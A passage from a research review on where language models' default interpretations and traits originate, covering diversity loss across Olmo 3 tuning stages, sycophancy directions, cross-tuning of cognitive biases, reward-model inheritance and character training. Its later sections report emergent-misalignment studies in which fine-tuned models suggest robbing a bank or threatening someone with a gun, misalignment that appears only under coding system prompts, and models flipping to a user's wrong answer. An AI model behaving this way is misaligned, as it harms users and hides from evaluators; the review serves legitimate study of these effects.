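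This is a small case study whose examples the researchers chose to illustrate their argument, and the base and tuned models received slightly different prompts. It also has no connection to a trait, since nobody would tune an assistant to believe in protective cats. It is useful because it shows how little a tuned model's reading share can reveal about the base model's, since 100/0 can follow from a base split of 62/26, 36/46 or 52/38.

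Another of the phrases can mean either "it protects the weak" or "it's the weak that protect it". The four base models chose the first meaning 92% to 100% of the time, and the tuned models 98% to 100%. Mo and colleagues attribute this to how often people write about protecting the weak. That is the most natural explanation, though they didn't count how often people do.

A similar default appears in a more ordinary kind of request. When a user asks for a function without naming a programming language, code models tend to write it in Python. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) found that when the prompt named no language, base models leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 comparisons with another language. The three exceptions all involved PHP. Tuned versions distinguished 12% more strongly, on average, between a prompt that named Python and one that named another language. The preference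 for Python existed before tuning, though a tester who saw only the tuned model might suspect that its developer had introduced it through training.

### Where the variety disappears

A tester who wants to find out which stage of tuning changed a default needs the versions of the model saved between stages, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes for Olmo 3. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, with 16 responses to each prompt. They converted each response to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the average distance between responses.

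The Think version of Olmo 3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The changes are percentages of the base model's variety:

| Version | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
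| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came in supervised fine-tuning, where it learned from about 2.3 million examples generated by only two teacher models. Instruct started from that narrow model and then trained on examples from more sources, which restored some of the variety before preference training removed it again. The same sequence of methods therefore had different effects at each stage, depending on the data. Skobelev and colleagues reviewed evidence that model families lose variety at different stages, and these two models did so even though they belong to the same family.

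Six other versions skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the variety on average but were much less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. Olmo's reinforcement learning uses no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the formula for the optimum with such a penalty doesn't apply to this stage.

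Tuning reduced variety partly by removing wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the narrowing remained when they looked only at correct responses. The share was 83% on a test of following instructions and 57% to 64% on mathematics, but less than 10% on one programming test, where tuning had mostly removed wrong answers. The instruction-following result is probably the closest guide to how tuning affects ambiguous requests, since neither reading of such a request is an error. On a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety.

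To test whether the reasoning format caused the narrowing, the researchers also made the Think models skip their reasoning. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but the variety of the final answers didn't recover, so the narrowing was in the models' parameters.

None of this measures what share of replies follows each reading of a request. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect narrowing but can't identify which perspectives disappeared. Sixteen edits to a function could differ a great deal in meaning even though all of them treat "can you suggest" as a request to edit rather than a request for suggestions, and sixteen similar-looking replies could include both readings.

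The format problem also affects some of these stage-by-stage comparisons. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) measured the variety of responses from an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, by how hard each response was to predict from the others, adjusted for its plausibility. The score fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after preference training and 0.281 in the final model. About three-quarters of the fall came at the first step, but training and format both changed at that step, because the base model received plain prompts and all the later versions received the chat format. Only the smaller falls after it were measured with the format unchanged.

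### Evidence from inside the models

A base model may lack a behaviour but already represent something that tuning later builds on. Researchers can look for this in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often summarise a behaviour as a direction, the difference between the average activations when the behaviour occurs and when it doesn't. Adding or subtracting that direction while the model runs can strengthen or weaken the behaviour.

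Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, used this method on base and tuned models from five families. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user saying the answer is C. The researchers counted a flip when a model gave the right answer without the cue and the suggested wrong answer with it.

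| Family | Flips, base | Flips, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four model families, flips were rare before tuning and common afterwards. A base model may have a lower flip count partly because it knows fewer answers and so has fewer to flip, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it. In OLMo 2, the flip rate among questions the model could answer without the cue rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

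Both versions of each model received the same prompts, so wording can't explain differences between them. But the prompts were formatted as conversations, and a base model may have ignored some cues because it didn't treat them as part of an exchange with a user.

The base models flipped too rarely for the researchers to calculate a direction from those flips. Instead, they gave the base model the questions on which the tuned model had or had not flipped, and checked whether its activations could be used to separate the two groups. The score is the probability that a random flipped question ranks above a random unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Flipped questions may just be harder, so the researchers repeated the test without the cues as a control.

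In the four families, the cue improved the base score by only 0.01 to 0.09 over the control, while the tuned models' directions beat a random direction by 0.20 to 0.31. Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning amplified a weak signal three- to fivefold and also turned it in a new direction. The multiple is rough because the two figures use different baselines, and it varies with the bias. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, the models already scored 0.70 before tuning and 0.83 after. For the other biases, such as an irrelevant fact or examples with wrong labels, they averaged 0.54 before tuning and 0.73 after.

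*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found a weaker form of the mechanism behind sycophantic agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It studied attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. The ten early heads with the strongest effect in the tuned model had less than half that effect in the base model, 0.051 compared with 0.116. Both models received questions with matched phrasing, but only the tuned model received them in a chat format.

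Character traits seem to originate even earlier. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to adopt a character, so the researchers described a character in the third person and asked what that character would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's wallet. They could extract usable directions after only 0.22% of pretraining, though humour developed much more slowly than evil. Directions from these early checkpoints could still push the fully tuned model towards the trait. The main results also held in a second model, Apertus 8B.

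Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impolite direction, while the effects of the evil and sycophantic directions weakened mainly during preference training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates these traits and that tuning adjusts how strongly they appear, as the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues would predict.

This need not contradict the finding that sycophancy comes largely from tuning, because the two studies measured different things. One tested whether a base model can portray a sycophantic character when the text calls for one. The other tested whether it gives in to a user when nothing in the text describes its character. A model can portray such a character without giving in to users by default, so finding a trait's direction in a base model isn't enough to show that the trait shaped the model's defaults. Under the definition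 used here, a disposition that tuning strengthened counts as tuned even if the trait originated earlier. Neither study tested how models interpret ambiguous requests.

### Base models that have learned from assistants

In the table of flips, only Qwen2.5's base model flipped more often than its tuned version. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the base model may have already picked up assistants' habits from its pretraining data. According to Qwen's technical report, the developers used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter and balance that data, and to write some of it. The researchers couldn't test this explanation with the models they had.

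If it is right, a base model can be a misleading control. Suppose tuning gave an older assistant a preference for reading A, and its text then entered the pretraining data of a new model. The new base model would already favour A, so anyone comparing it with its tuned version would attribute the preference to corpus frequency. In a sense that would be correct, since the reading is common in the new model's training text, but the original cause would be the older assistant's tuning. Filtering can have the same effect even if no assistant wrote any of the text, because a tuned model that scores documents may keep more of those that match its preferences.

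This matters for the translation study because all of its base models come from the Qwen family. It might have made their base and tuned versions more alike, though the large differences in entropy show that they were still far from identical.

Base models trained without synthetic text from earlier language models may be hard to find. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's old davinci-002 as the last model in its comparison trained without such text. Davinci-002 matched human writing very well for its age, but the best match overall was the much newer base version of Llama 3.1, so a later base model isn't necessarily less like human text.

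If a developer publishes pretraining checkpoints, a tester can use an earlier one as a second control. The Olmo team added instruction data late in base training, so a checkpoint from before that point should show whether a default was already present. That checkpoint doesn't rule out the influence of assistant-written text from the web, and a very early one may not be able to interpret the request. Cross-tuning, which swaps the tuning data of two base models, can show whether a default follows the base model or the tuning data, but anything inherited from older assistants during pretraining would still count as part of the base model.

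## How much of a default comes from pretraining text

The simplest way for pretraining to produce a default is through frequency, where the model chooses the reading that was most common in its training text. Company names are a convenient test because many are also ordinary words or people's names. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six tuned models on 49 such names, including Apple, Amazon and Boeing. All six could describe both meanings of every name when the prompt specified which one.

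The researchers asked each model to group lists of names by what they had in common, to find out which meaning it used by default. All the models treated the animal and fruit names as animals and fruits, but the names of people and places as companies. The researchers then asked for a fact that suited one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth. The models answered about the right thing 85.4% of the time when the fact suited their default meaning, and 74.5% of the time when it didn't. Naming the type, as in "the founding year of company Apple", raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%.

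Sedova and colleagues suspected that the models preferred the meaning that appeared more often in the training text. They estimated this frequency from Wikipedia page views, which matched the results for people's names fairly well. The person's page had more views than the company's for only three of the ten names: Disney, Tesla and Versace. When asked for a date of birth, the models answered about a person in 17 of 18 cases for these three names, but in only 20 of 42 cases for the other seven. Boeing's company page had about 16 times as many views as its founder's, and none of the six models answered about the founder.

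Popularity mattered much less when the question clearly pointed to one meaning. The company called Tempo had about 28,000 page views, against 5.4 million for the ordinary word, yet all six models answered about the company when asked for Tempo's founding year. Even when both meanings fit, the models didn't always choose the more popular one. The jaguar's page had more views than the car maker's, but no model took "the speed for Jaguar" to mean the animal's speed, probably because cars have speeds too. Page views also measure what people look up rather than what they write about. Because all six models were tuned, the study can't show how much of the preference for popular meanings was there before tuning.

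A model can stick to its preferred reading even when the user rules it out. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,832 questions that people had typed into Google, more than half of them ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" is Merry Clayton for the recording and Lisa Fischer for the tour. In one condition, the researchers reworded each ambiguous question to specify the intended meaning. Depending on the model, about 5% to 7% of all answers, equivalent to roughly 8% to 11% of the ambiguous questions, were then wrong for that meaning but right for another meaning of the original question.

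Baan and colleagues suggest that the models may default to a salient reading so strongly that the clarification has no effect. They also note that a model may lack the answer for the other reading. A model trained only on text about the recording might answer "Merry Clayton" to either version of the question. The clearer wording raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points but Qwen3-8B's by only 0.6, which suggests that missing knowledge was a large part of the smaller model's problem. If the less salient readings were rare in the training text, that could explain both the strong default and the missing knowledge, but the study didn't measure how common the readings were.

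### Counting readings in a training corpus

To test the frequency explanation properly, a tester must count how often each reading occurs in the text the model learned from. This is possible if the developer has released that text, as the Allen Institute for AI has for Olmo 3. The tester searches the corpus for the request and close variants, draws a random sample of the matches with their surrounding text, and labels what each one meant. Each label's share of the sample is an estimate of that reading's frequency in the corpus.

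The labelling step is essential because a word count doesn't distinguish between a word's meanings. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. "Alex must be at school" can state an obligation or a conclusion drawn from Alex's empty bedroom. In mostly written American English, "must" has the first kind of meaning 84% of the time. "May" expresses possibility 83% of the time and a meaning such as permission the other 17%.

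Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 uses of "may" and 4,000 of "must". These totals don't help predict whether a model will read "Sam may leave" as permission. Based on the published shares, about 8,300 uses of "may" express possibility and 1,700 express permission or similar meanings, so the log-odds of the possibility reading are log(8,300/1,700), or 1.59. About 3,360 uses of "must" express obligation, nearly twice the number of permission uses of "may", although "must" is the rarer word.

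The tester doesn't need to label all 10,000 uses. A random sample of 200 would give the 83% with a standard error of less than 3 percentage points. Labelling mistakes can do more damage, especially when one reading is rare. Suppose that reading A's true share is 20%, and that an automatic labeller recognises 90% of the A cases but also labels 20% of the B cases as A. The measured share is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

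A tester who learns the two error rates by checking some of the labels by hand can calculate the true share as (0.34 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.2.

The choice of text also matters, as it did in the dispute over whether exposure explains people's preferred readings. In recordings of mothers talking to young children, "must" expresses a conclusion 65% of the time, whereas in written text it more often expresses an obligation.

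Başar and colleagues tested whether untuned models lean towards the more common meaning of a word. They compared a model's internal representation of "may" or "must" in a sentence with its average representation of each meaning. For isolated sentences from film subtitles and parliamentary debates, GPT-2's representation matched the correct meaning in 99% of cases where "must" stated an obligation, but in only 8% of cases where it expressed a conclusion. When a preceding sentence made the meaning clear, both figures were 97%. This is what the frequency explanation predicts: the model defaults to the more common meaning only when the context doesn't settle it. However, in a small set of isolated sentences spoken to children, GPT-2 did worse on the meaning of "may" that is more common in general text.

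The shares in that study came from earlier research on other texts, not from the models' own training data. The researchers explain that labelling enough of that data by hand would be a huge task, and that automatic labelling would depend on the kind of models they were testing. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to automatic labelling. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes relabelling the meanings of 226,036 words in context for $866 with GPT-5.5 (about $4 per 1,000 labels) and for $155 with the open model Gemma 4 31B. The results could still be circular if the labelling model shares the tested model's default, although the labeller can use the surrounding text and people can check a sample of its work.

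Grammatical forms are easier to count than meanings because software can recognise them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, used a grammar parser on two open corpora, Dolma and the Pile, to count pairs of constructions such as "donated the books to the library" and the odd-sounding "donated the library the books". Between 92% and 96% of the parser's matches agreed with hand labels. The researchers then chose verbs of similar overall frequency and measured how much less predictable the unusual form was for base models. For Llama 2 7B, the difference was 2.36 bits per word if the verb had one dominant alternative form, and 0.91 if it didn't. The frequency of the competing form therefore had an effect that verb frequency couldn't explain. When the researchers changed the frequencies in a fine-tuning experiment, the models' preferences moved in the predicted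 direction, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, labelled documents by their meaning rather than their form. They randomly sampled about 474,000 English documents from Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, and took smaller samples from other corpora. They used language models to classify whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, after checking the classifier against 200 documents labelled by two people. The balance of opinion in Dolma 3 had a correlation of 0.92 with the opinions in the Olmo 3 base model's output. After supervised fine-tuning, the opinions in the model's output had a correlation of 0.96 with those in the fine-tuning data.

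Each of these correlations is based on only eight policies, which weakens the evidence that models repeat the balance of their training text. The pretraining corpora also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's opinions might match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. The tuning data leaned the same way as the pretraining text, so the correlations can't separate the effects of the two. Ceron and colleagues note that their correlations don't establish a cause.

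Outsiders cannot count words in training text that the developer keeps private, but if the model's parameters are public, they may be able to estimate the counts from its internal representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) fits a statistical model that uses those representations to predict how often a term, or a pair such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles", appeared in the training data. A statistical model fitted on one language model also worked on another, without any counts from the second model's training data. Because the method estimates only how often terms appear, it has the same limitation as a word count.

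### Swapping the tuning data

Cross-tuning tests the base model's influence more directly and doesn't require counting readings. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) introduced it in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to find the origin of cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. They started with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose published tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. OLMo had been tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks with short instructions and answers.

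The researchers tuned each base model on each dataset and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which determine chance features of training such as the order of the examples. This produced 12 newly tuned models. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of added parameters, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2.

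They then scored each model on 32 biases by comparing its answers across matched prompts. In the test for anchoring, for example, a manager decides what share of resources to allocate to a project. One version of the prompt asks only for the share, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores range from −1 to 1, and are positive when the answers moved in the direction typical of people and negative when they moved the opposite way.

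The 32 scores together form a profile for each model. If pretraining determines the biases, models with the same base should have similar profiles whichever data they were tuned on. If the tuning data determines them, models tuned on the same data should be similar. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. For one model, it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other models in its group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. The scores are then averaged over all the models. A result near 1 means two tight and well-separated groups, and a result near 0 means that the grouping says little about which models are alike.

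Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. The researchers repeated the analysis with 6,000 scores per model, one for each scenario in 30 of the tests, and got 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for tuning data. A clustering algorithm that divided the models into two groups, without information about their training, did about as well as grouping by base model. With 6,000 scores per model, its groups matched the base models with only two exceptions.

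The base model was a better predictor of a model's profile than the tuning data, but still a weak one. In the analysis of 32 scores, profiles with the same base were on average 11% closer together than profiles with different bases, compared with 4% for tuning data. The grouping by base model was statistically significant, but the test treats the models as independent cases even though they came from only two base models.

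Some individual biases followed the tuning data instead. The table shows scores for two of them, averaged over three seeds. The first, a form of belief bias, is how much more readily a model accepts a valid argument when the conclusion is believable than when it is about made-up things. The second, loss aversion, is giving more weight to losses than to equal gains.

| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
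|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Changing the tuning data made almost no difference to belief bias, while changing the base model made almost no difference to loss aversion. Among 32 biases, a few would fit either pattern by chance, so the loss-aversion result isn't firm evidence about that bias. But it does illustrate why an average over many behaviours can't show where a particular default came from.

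### Differences between random seeds

Two models with the same base and tuning data could still behave quite differently if they were tuned with different random seeds. Across the four combinations, the standard deviation between seeds averaged between 0.08 and 0.13, and the researchers treated any score within 0.088 of zero as indistinguishable from no bias. When they tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 with three seeds, its scores for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Overall accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of broad knowledge, hardly changed between seeds, so it did not reveal these differences.

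Averaging over seeds helped somewhat. The average scores correlated 0.49 with those of the published tuned OLMo and 0.59 with those of the published Flan-T5. Some large gaps remained. The published Flan-T5 scored 0.86 on status-quo bias, while the three new versions averaged 0.19. The lighter training method and the smaller dataset may explain part of that gap.

A developer usually releases only one tuned model. If default readings of a request vary between seeds as much as some of these biases do, a strong default in that model could be an accident of its training run. Sampling the model thousands of times wouldn't reveal this, because the default could still be stable across samples.

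### A check on Llama 2 and Mistral

OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so grouping by base model doesn't isolate the effect of the text, or of how often anything appears in it. The researchers also tested six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are much more alike. Those groups had tuned the full models on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

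The silhouette score was 0.096 for grouping by base model and 0.014 for grouping by tuning data, much the same as in the main experiment. This supports the main finding by making it less likely that the earlier result came only from T5's unusual architecture or from the light training method. But the check isn't strong evidence by itself, because there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten.

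### Tuning can strengthen a bias that the base model shapes

Two years earlier, some of the same researchers had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base and tuned models from three families and found that tuning often introduced or strengthened biases. It tested belief bias and the certainty effect, which is the tendency to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. In the table, the base model's score comes first and the tuned model's second.

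| Bias | GPT-3 (davinci to text-davinci-003) | T5 to Flan-T5 | Mistral to Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

Results for a third bias, the decoy effect, were mixed. (A decoy is an option that nobody should want, added to make another option look better.)

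Both conclusions can be true because the 2023 comparison was between a model and its earlier version, while cross-tuning compares different tuned models with one another. For example, before tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero for belief bias on valid arguments, at 0.04 and −0.03. After tuning on either dataset, OLMo scored about −0.2 and T5 about 0.1. Tuning brought out a bias in both models, but its direction depended on the model.

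Itzhak and colleagues explain this by proposing a latent bias that forms in pretraining and becomes visible only after tuning. They assumed this explanation when designing the cross-tuning experiment and didn't test it separately. A near-zero score may also mean that the base model wasn't really doing the task. In the 2023 study, the researchers took a base model's answer to be the listed option it gave the highest probability, and a model that favours the same option in every prompt scores zero.

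If a base model gives each reading about equally often and the tuned model gives one much more often, tuning clearly changed the default, and the change may be part of a disposition that tuning produced. But the tuning data didn't necessarily favour that reading, because the same data might have pushed another base model away from it.

### Preference training has a base model too

The cross-tuning experiment used only supervised fine-tuning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to reward models. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it has its own pretraining history.

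The researchers recorded how ten leading reward models scored every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and similar questions. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while models built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models.

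Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but it remained after about 77,000 preference pairs. Around 100,000 pairs seemed enough to largely remove it. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training.

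In the formula for reward training, the reward difference divided by β was the candidate for a tuned disposition, but that difference can include leanings the reward model inherited from its own base model. Suppose such a leaning makes the reward model score reading A 0.1 higher than reading B, although the annotators had no preference. With a β of 0.1, that adds 1 to the log-odds of A and turns an even split into 73/27. The shift would look like a preference from the tuning data, but it would come from pretraining, possibly that of a different model. A reversal of the base model's default is otherwise good evidence of a tuned preference, but it could also arise this way.

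### How far the result reaches

None of these experiments measured how a model interprets an unclear request. A cognitive bias score compares answers to two fairly clear prompts, and a model could be prone to anchoring without interpreting "make this better" consistently. The questions about the greatest thing ever are closer because they have many reasonable answers, but the model's one-word answers are opinions, not interpretations of an unclear request.

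The models and the tuning were also modest by current standards. OLMo-7B appeared in a 2024 paper and T5-11B in a 2020 paper, and the experiment tuned them on about 350,000 examples. Olmo 3's reasoning version used more than six times as many in supervised fine-tuning alone. The narrowing gap between the reward models suggests that with more tuning, the tuning data can override more of the base model's influence.

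The largest uncertainty is about the kind of tuning data. Tulu-2 and Flan both teach a model to follow instructions in general, and neither is designed to give it a particular character. If two datasets shift a behaviour by similar amounts, swapping them will make little difference, even if the shift is large. Persona training, which teaches one trait through many examples, could differ much more from ordinary instruction data. The share of a behaviour that "comes from pretraining" therefore depends on how much the base models vary, and how much the tuning datasets vary, in the experiment used to measure it.

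Tuning can push different models strongly toward the same behaviour, such as sycophancy. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, tuning made four model families far more likely to follow a misleading cue, even though they had different developers and pretraining text. A cross-tuning experiment that swapped data among these families might make the tuning data appear to have little effect, simply because all of it encouraged the same behaviour.

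## Training in a known trait and looking for it on open prompts

People outside a company rarely know exactly which traits its tuning favoured, so they can't check whether the traits they infer from an assistant's default interpretations are correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by tuning a chosen trait into a model themselves and then testing whether it shows up in the model's responses to open questions and choices that the training never covered.

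Researchers who also tune a matched model on neutral data can compare how often each model makes a given choice, which they can't do with a single assistant.

### Eleven trained personas

Anthropic and OpenAI train the characters of their assistants but don't publish the full method. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open version and uses it to give 11 personas to three small models already trained as assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas include a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides harmful intent behind helpful-sounding advice.

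For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements describing the character. Given these statements, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts as usual. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the small model to prefer the in-character replies to its own. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those.

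To measure the result without relying on self-description, the researchers gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", drawn at random from a list of about 150. They told it to adopt one without saying which, and then answer an ordinary user's message. They then used GLM 4.5 Air to judge which trait each answer showed. From 25,000 answers, they gave each trait an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, so dividing a gap by 174 converts it to log-odds.

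Before training, the three models ranked the traits differently, with an average correlation of 0.44. After all three had learned the loving persona, the correlation rose to 0.87. The models also became less likely to choose opposing traits such as arrogance, although the written statements described only the traits the researchers wanted.

In the cross-tuning experiment, the base model predicted a model's biases better than the tuning data did. In this experiment, the same persona training made three different models much more alike, so persona data may override a model's starting point more than ordinary instruction data does. But GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the training examples and judged the results, so some of the agreement could reflect how it interprets each trait. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also compared the trained models with the originals, not with models given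 the same amount of training on neutral replies.

The researchers ran the trait test with three different instructions, telling the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like it, or one at random. The random instruction is a useful check because a preference that appears under it can't just be the model's answer to a question about what it likes.

The researchers also tried to make the models break character by adding instructions such as to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. A classifier trained to recognise the 11 personas could still identify personas instilled by training fairly reliably, but models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. In another test, the original model gave the first reply and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more." The classifier scored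 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1 on these continuations, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models that had skipped the reflections and self-conversations.

These tests mostly detect a model's manner, which can change without affecting how the model interprets a request. In one of the paper's examples, the interpretation may have changed too. The question "Where can I buy steroids?" could come from a bodybuilder or a patient. The sarcastic model joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, while a model trained to care about human flourishing brought up medical uses. These are single replies that the researchers picked as examples, so they show only that such a difference is possible.

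### Trained and prompted models on the same tasks

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared trained, prompted and unmodified versions of four small assistants. They used two preferences from the Myers-Briggs personality test: Thinking, which emphasises logic and consistency, and Feeling, which emphasises values and relationships. Using 12,159 pairs of replies, they trained one version of each assistant to prefer the Thinking reply in each pair and another to prefer the Feeling reply. Because both versions learned from the same text, a difference between them can't come from the topics or the format.

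In one task, the models had to label indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, such as "I'd rather just go to bed," as yes, no, conditional or unclear. The unmodified Llama 3.2 3B chose "unclear" 23.9% of the time, the Thinking version 2.7% and the Feeling version 72.4%. The other three models moved in the same directions. This is a large effect on interpretation, but the models were labelling someone else's words rather than acting on a request. A model that had only learned to favour noncommittal labels would produce the same result.

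The researchers then gave each trained model a prompt asking for the opposite preference. In 73.9% of 138 comparisons, the model still differed from the unmodified model in the same direction as before. These comparisons count as retained even if most of the effect disappeared. For example, when choosing between two machines with uncertain rewards, the unmodified Llama 3.2 3B picked the less-tested machine 74.3% of the time and the Feeling version 31.3%. With a Thinking prompt, the figures were 78.6% and 66.3%, so the gap shrank from 43 points to about 12.

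A questionnaire would have misrepresented these models. Prompts changed their questionnaire answers far more than training did, but on the machine task, Thinking training raised Llama 3.2 3B's rate from 74.3% to 84.2%, while a Thinking prompt raised it only to 78.6%.

### When narrow tuning affects unrelated answers

Researchers in those two studies trained the trait directly, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a trait could also appear without direct training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A control model tuned on secure code didn't show it.

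*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 chosen in advance. A tester who picks ambiguous requests after seeing how models respond could exaggerate a trait's rate in the same way.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Matched sets of good advice didn't cause it. One test prompt was "I need money, and quick. Brainstorm 10 ideas." GPT-4o normally starts with freelance work, but after training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank. The prompt doesn't say that the ideas should be legal, and the training changed how the model filled that in.

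Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which gave the model a score but no bad answers to copy. They suggest that training draws on something the model already represents, which would fit the evidence that directions for character traits form early in pretraining. About 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

The effect is less general than these results suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. The models completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. On a ten-point scale of alignment,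 the version trained on insecure code scored 3.1 points lower than the version trained on secure code in one run and 4.4 points lower in the other.

Larger models were more susceptible. This fits with *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which tested four large models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions and found lower alignment scores in all four after training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, it appeared only after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding behaviour. A model can therefore learn a narrow behaviour almost completely without showing a broader trait.

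The replies used in training also matter. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers written in an evil character, and both models became clearly misaligned. Training them on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice had almost no effect, although such advice had strongly affected GPT-4o. The content of the pretraining text seems to matter less, at least for the differences tested so far. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining data all became misaligned after training on each of three narrow datasets.

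Open prompts can also miss a trait that training produced. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful replies. The models looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. They did this more often when the training data contained more insecure code. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on data that was half harmful advice and half ordinary chat, and only one showed notable misalignment on standard questions, at 18%. Real tuning data is much more varied than a file of insecure code, so a model with normal defaults on open requests could still have a trained trait that appears in particular contexts.

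### Traits learned from characters in stories

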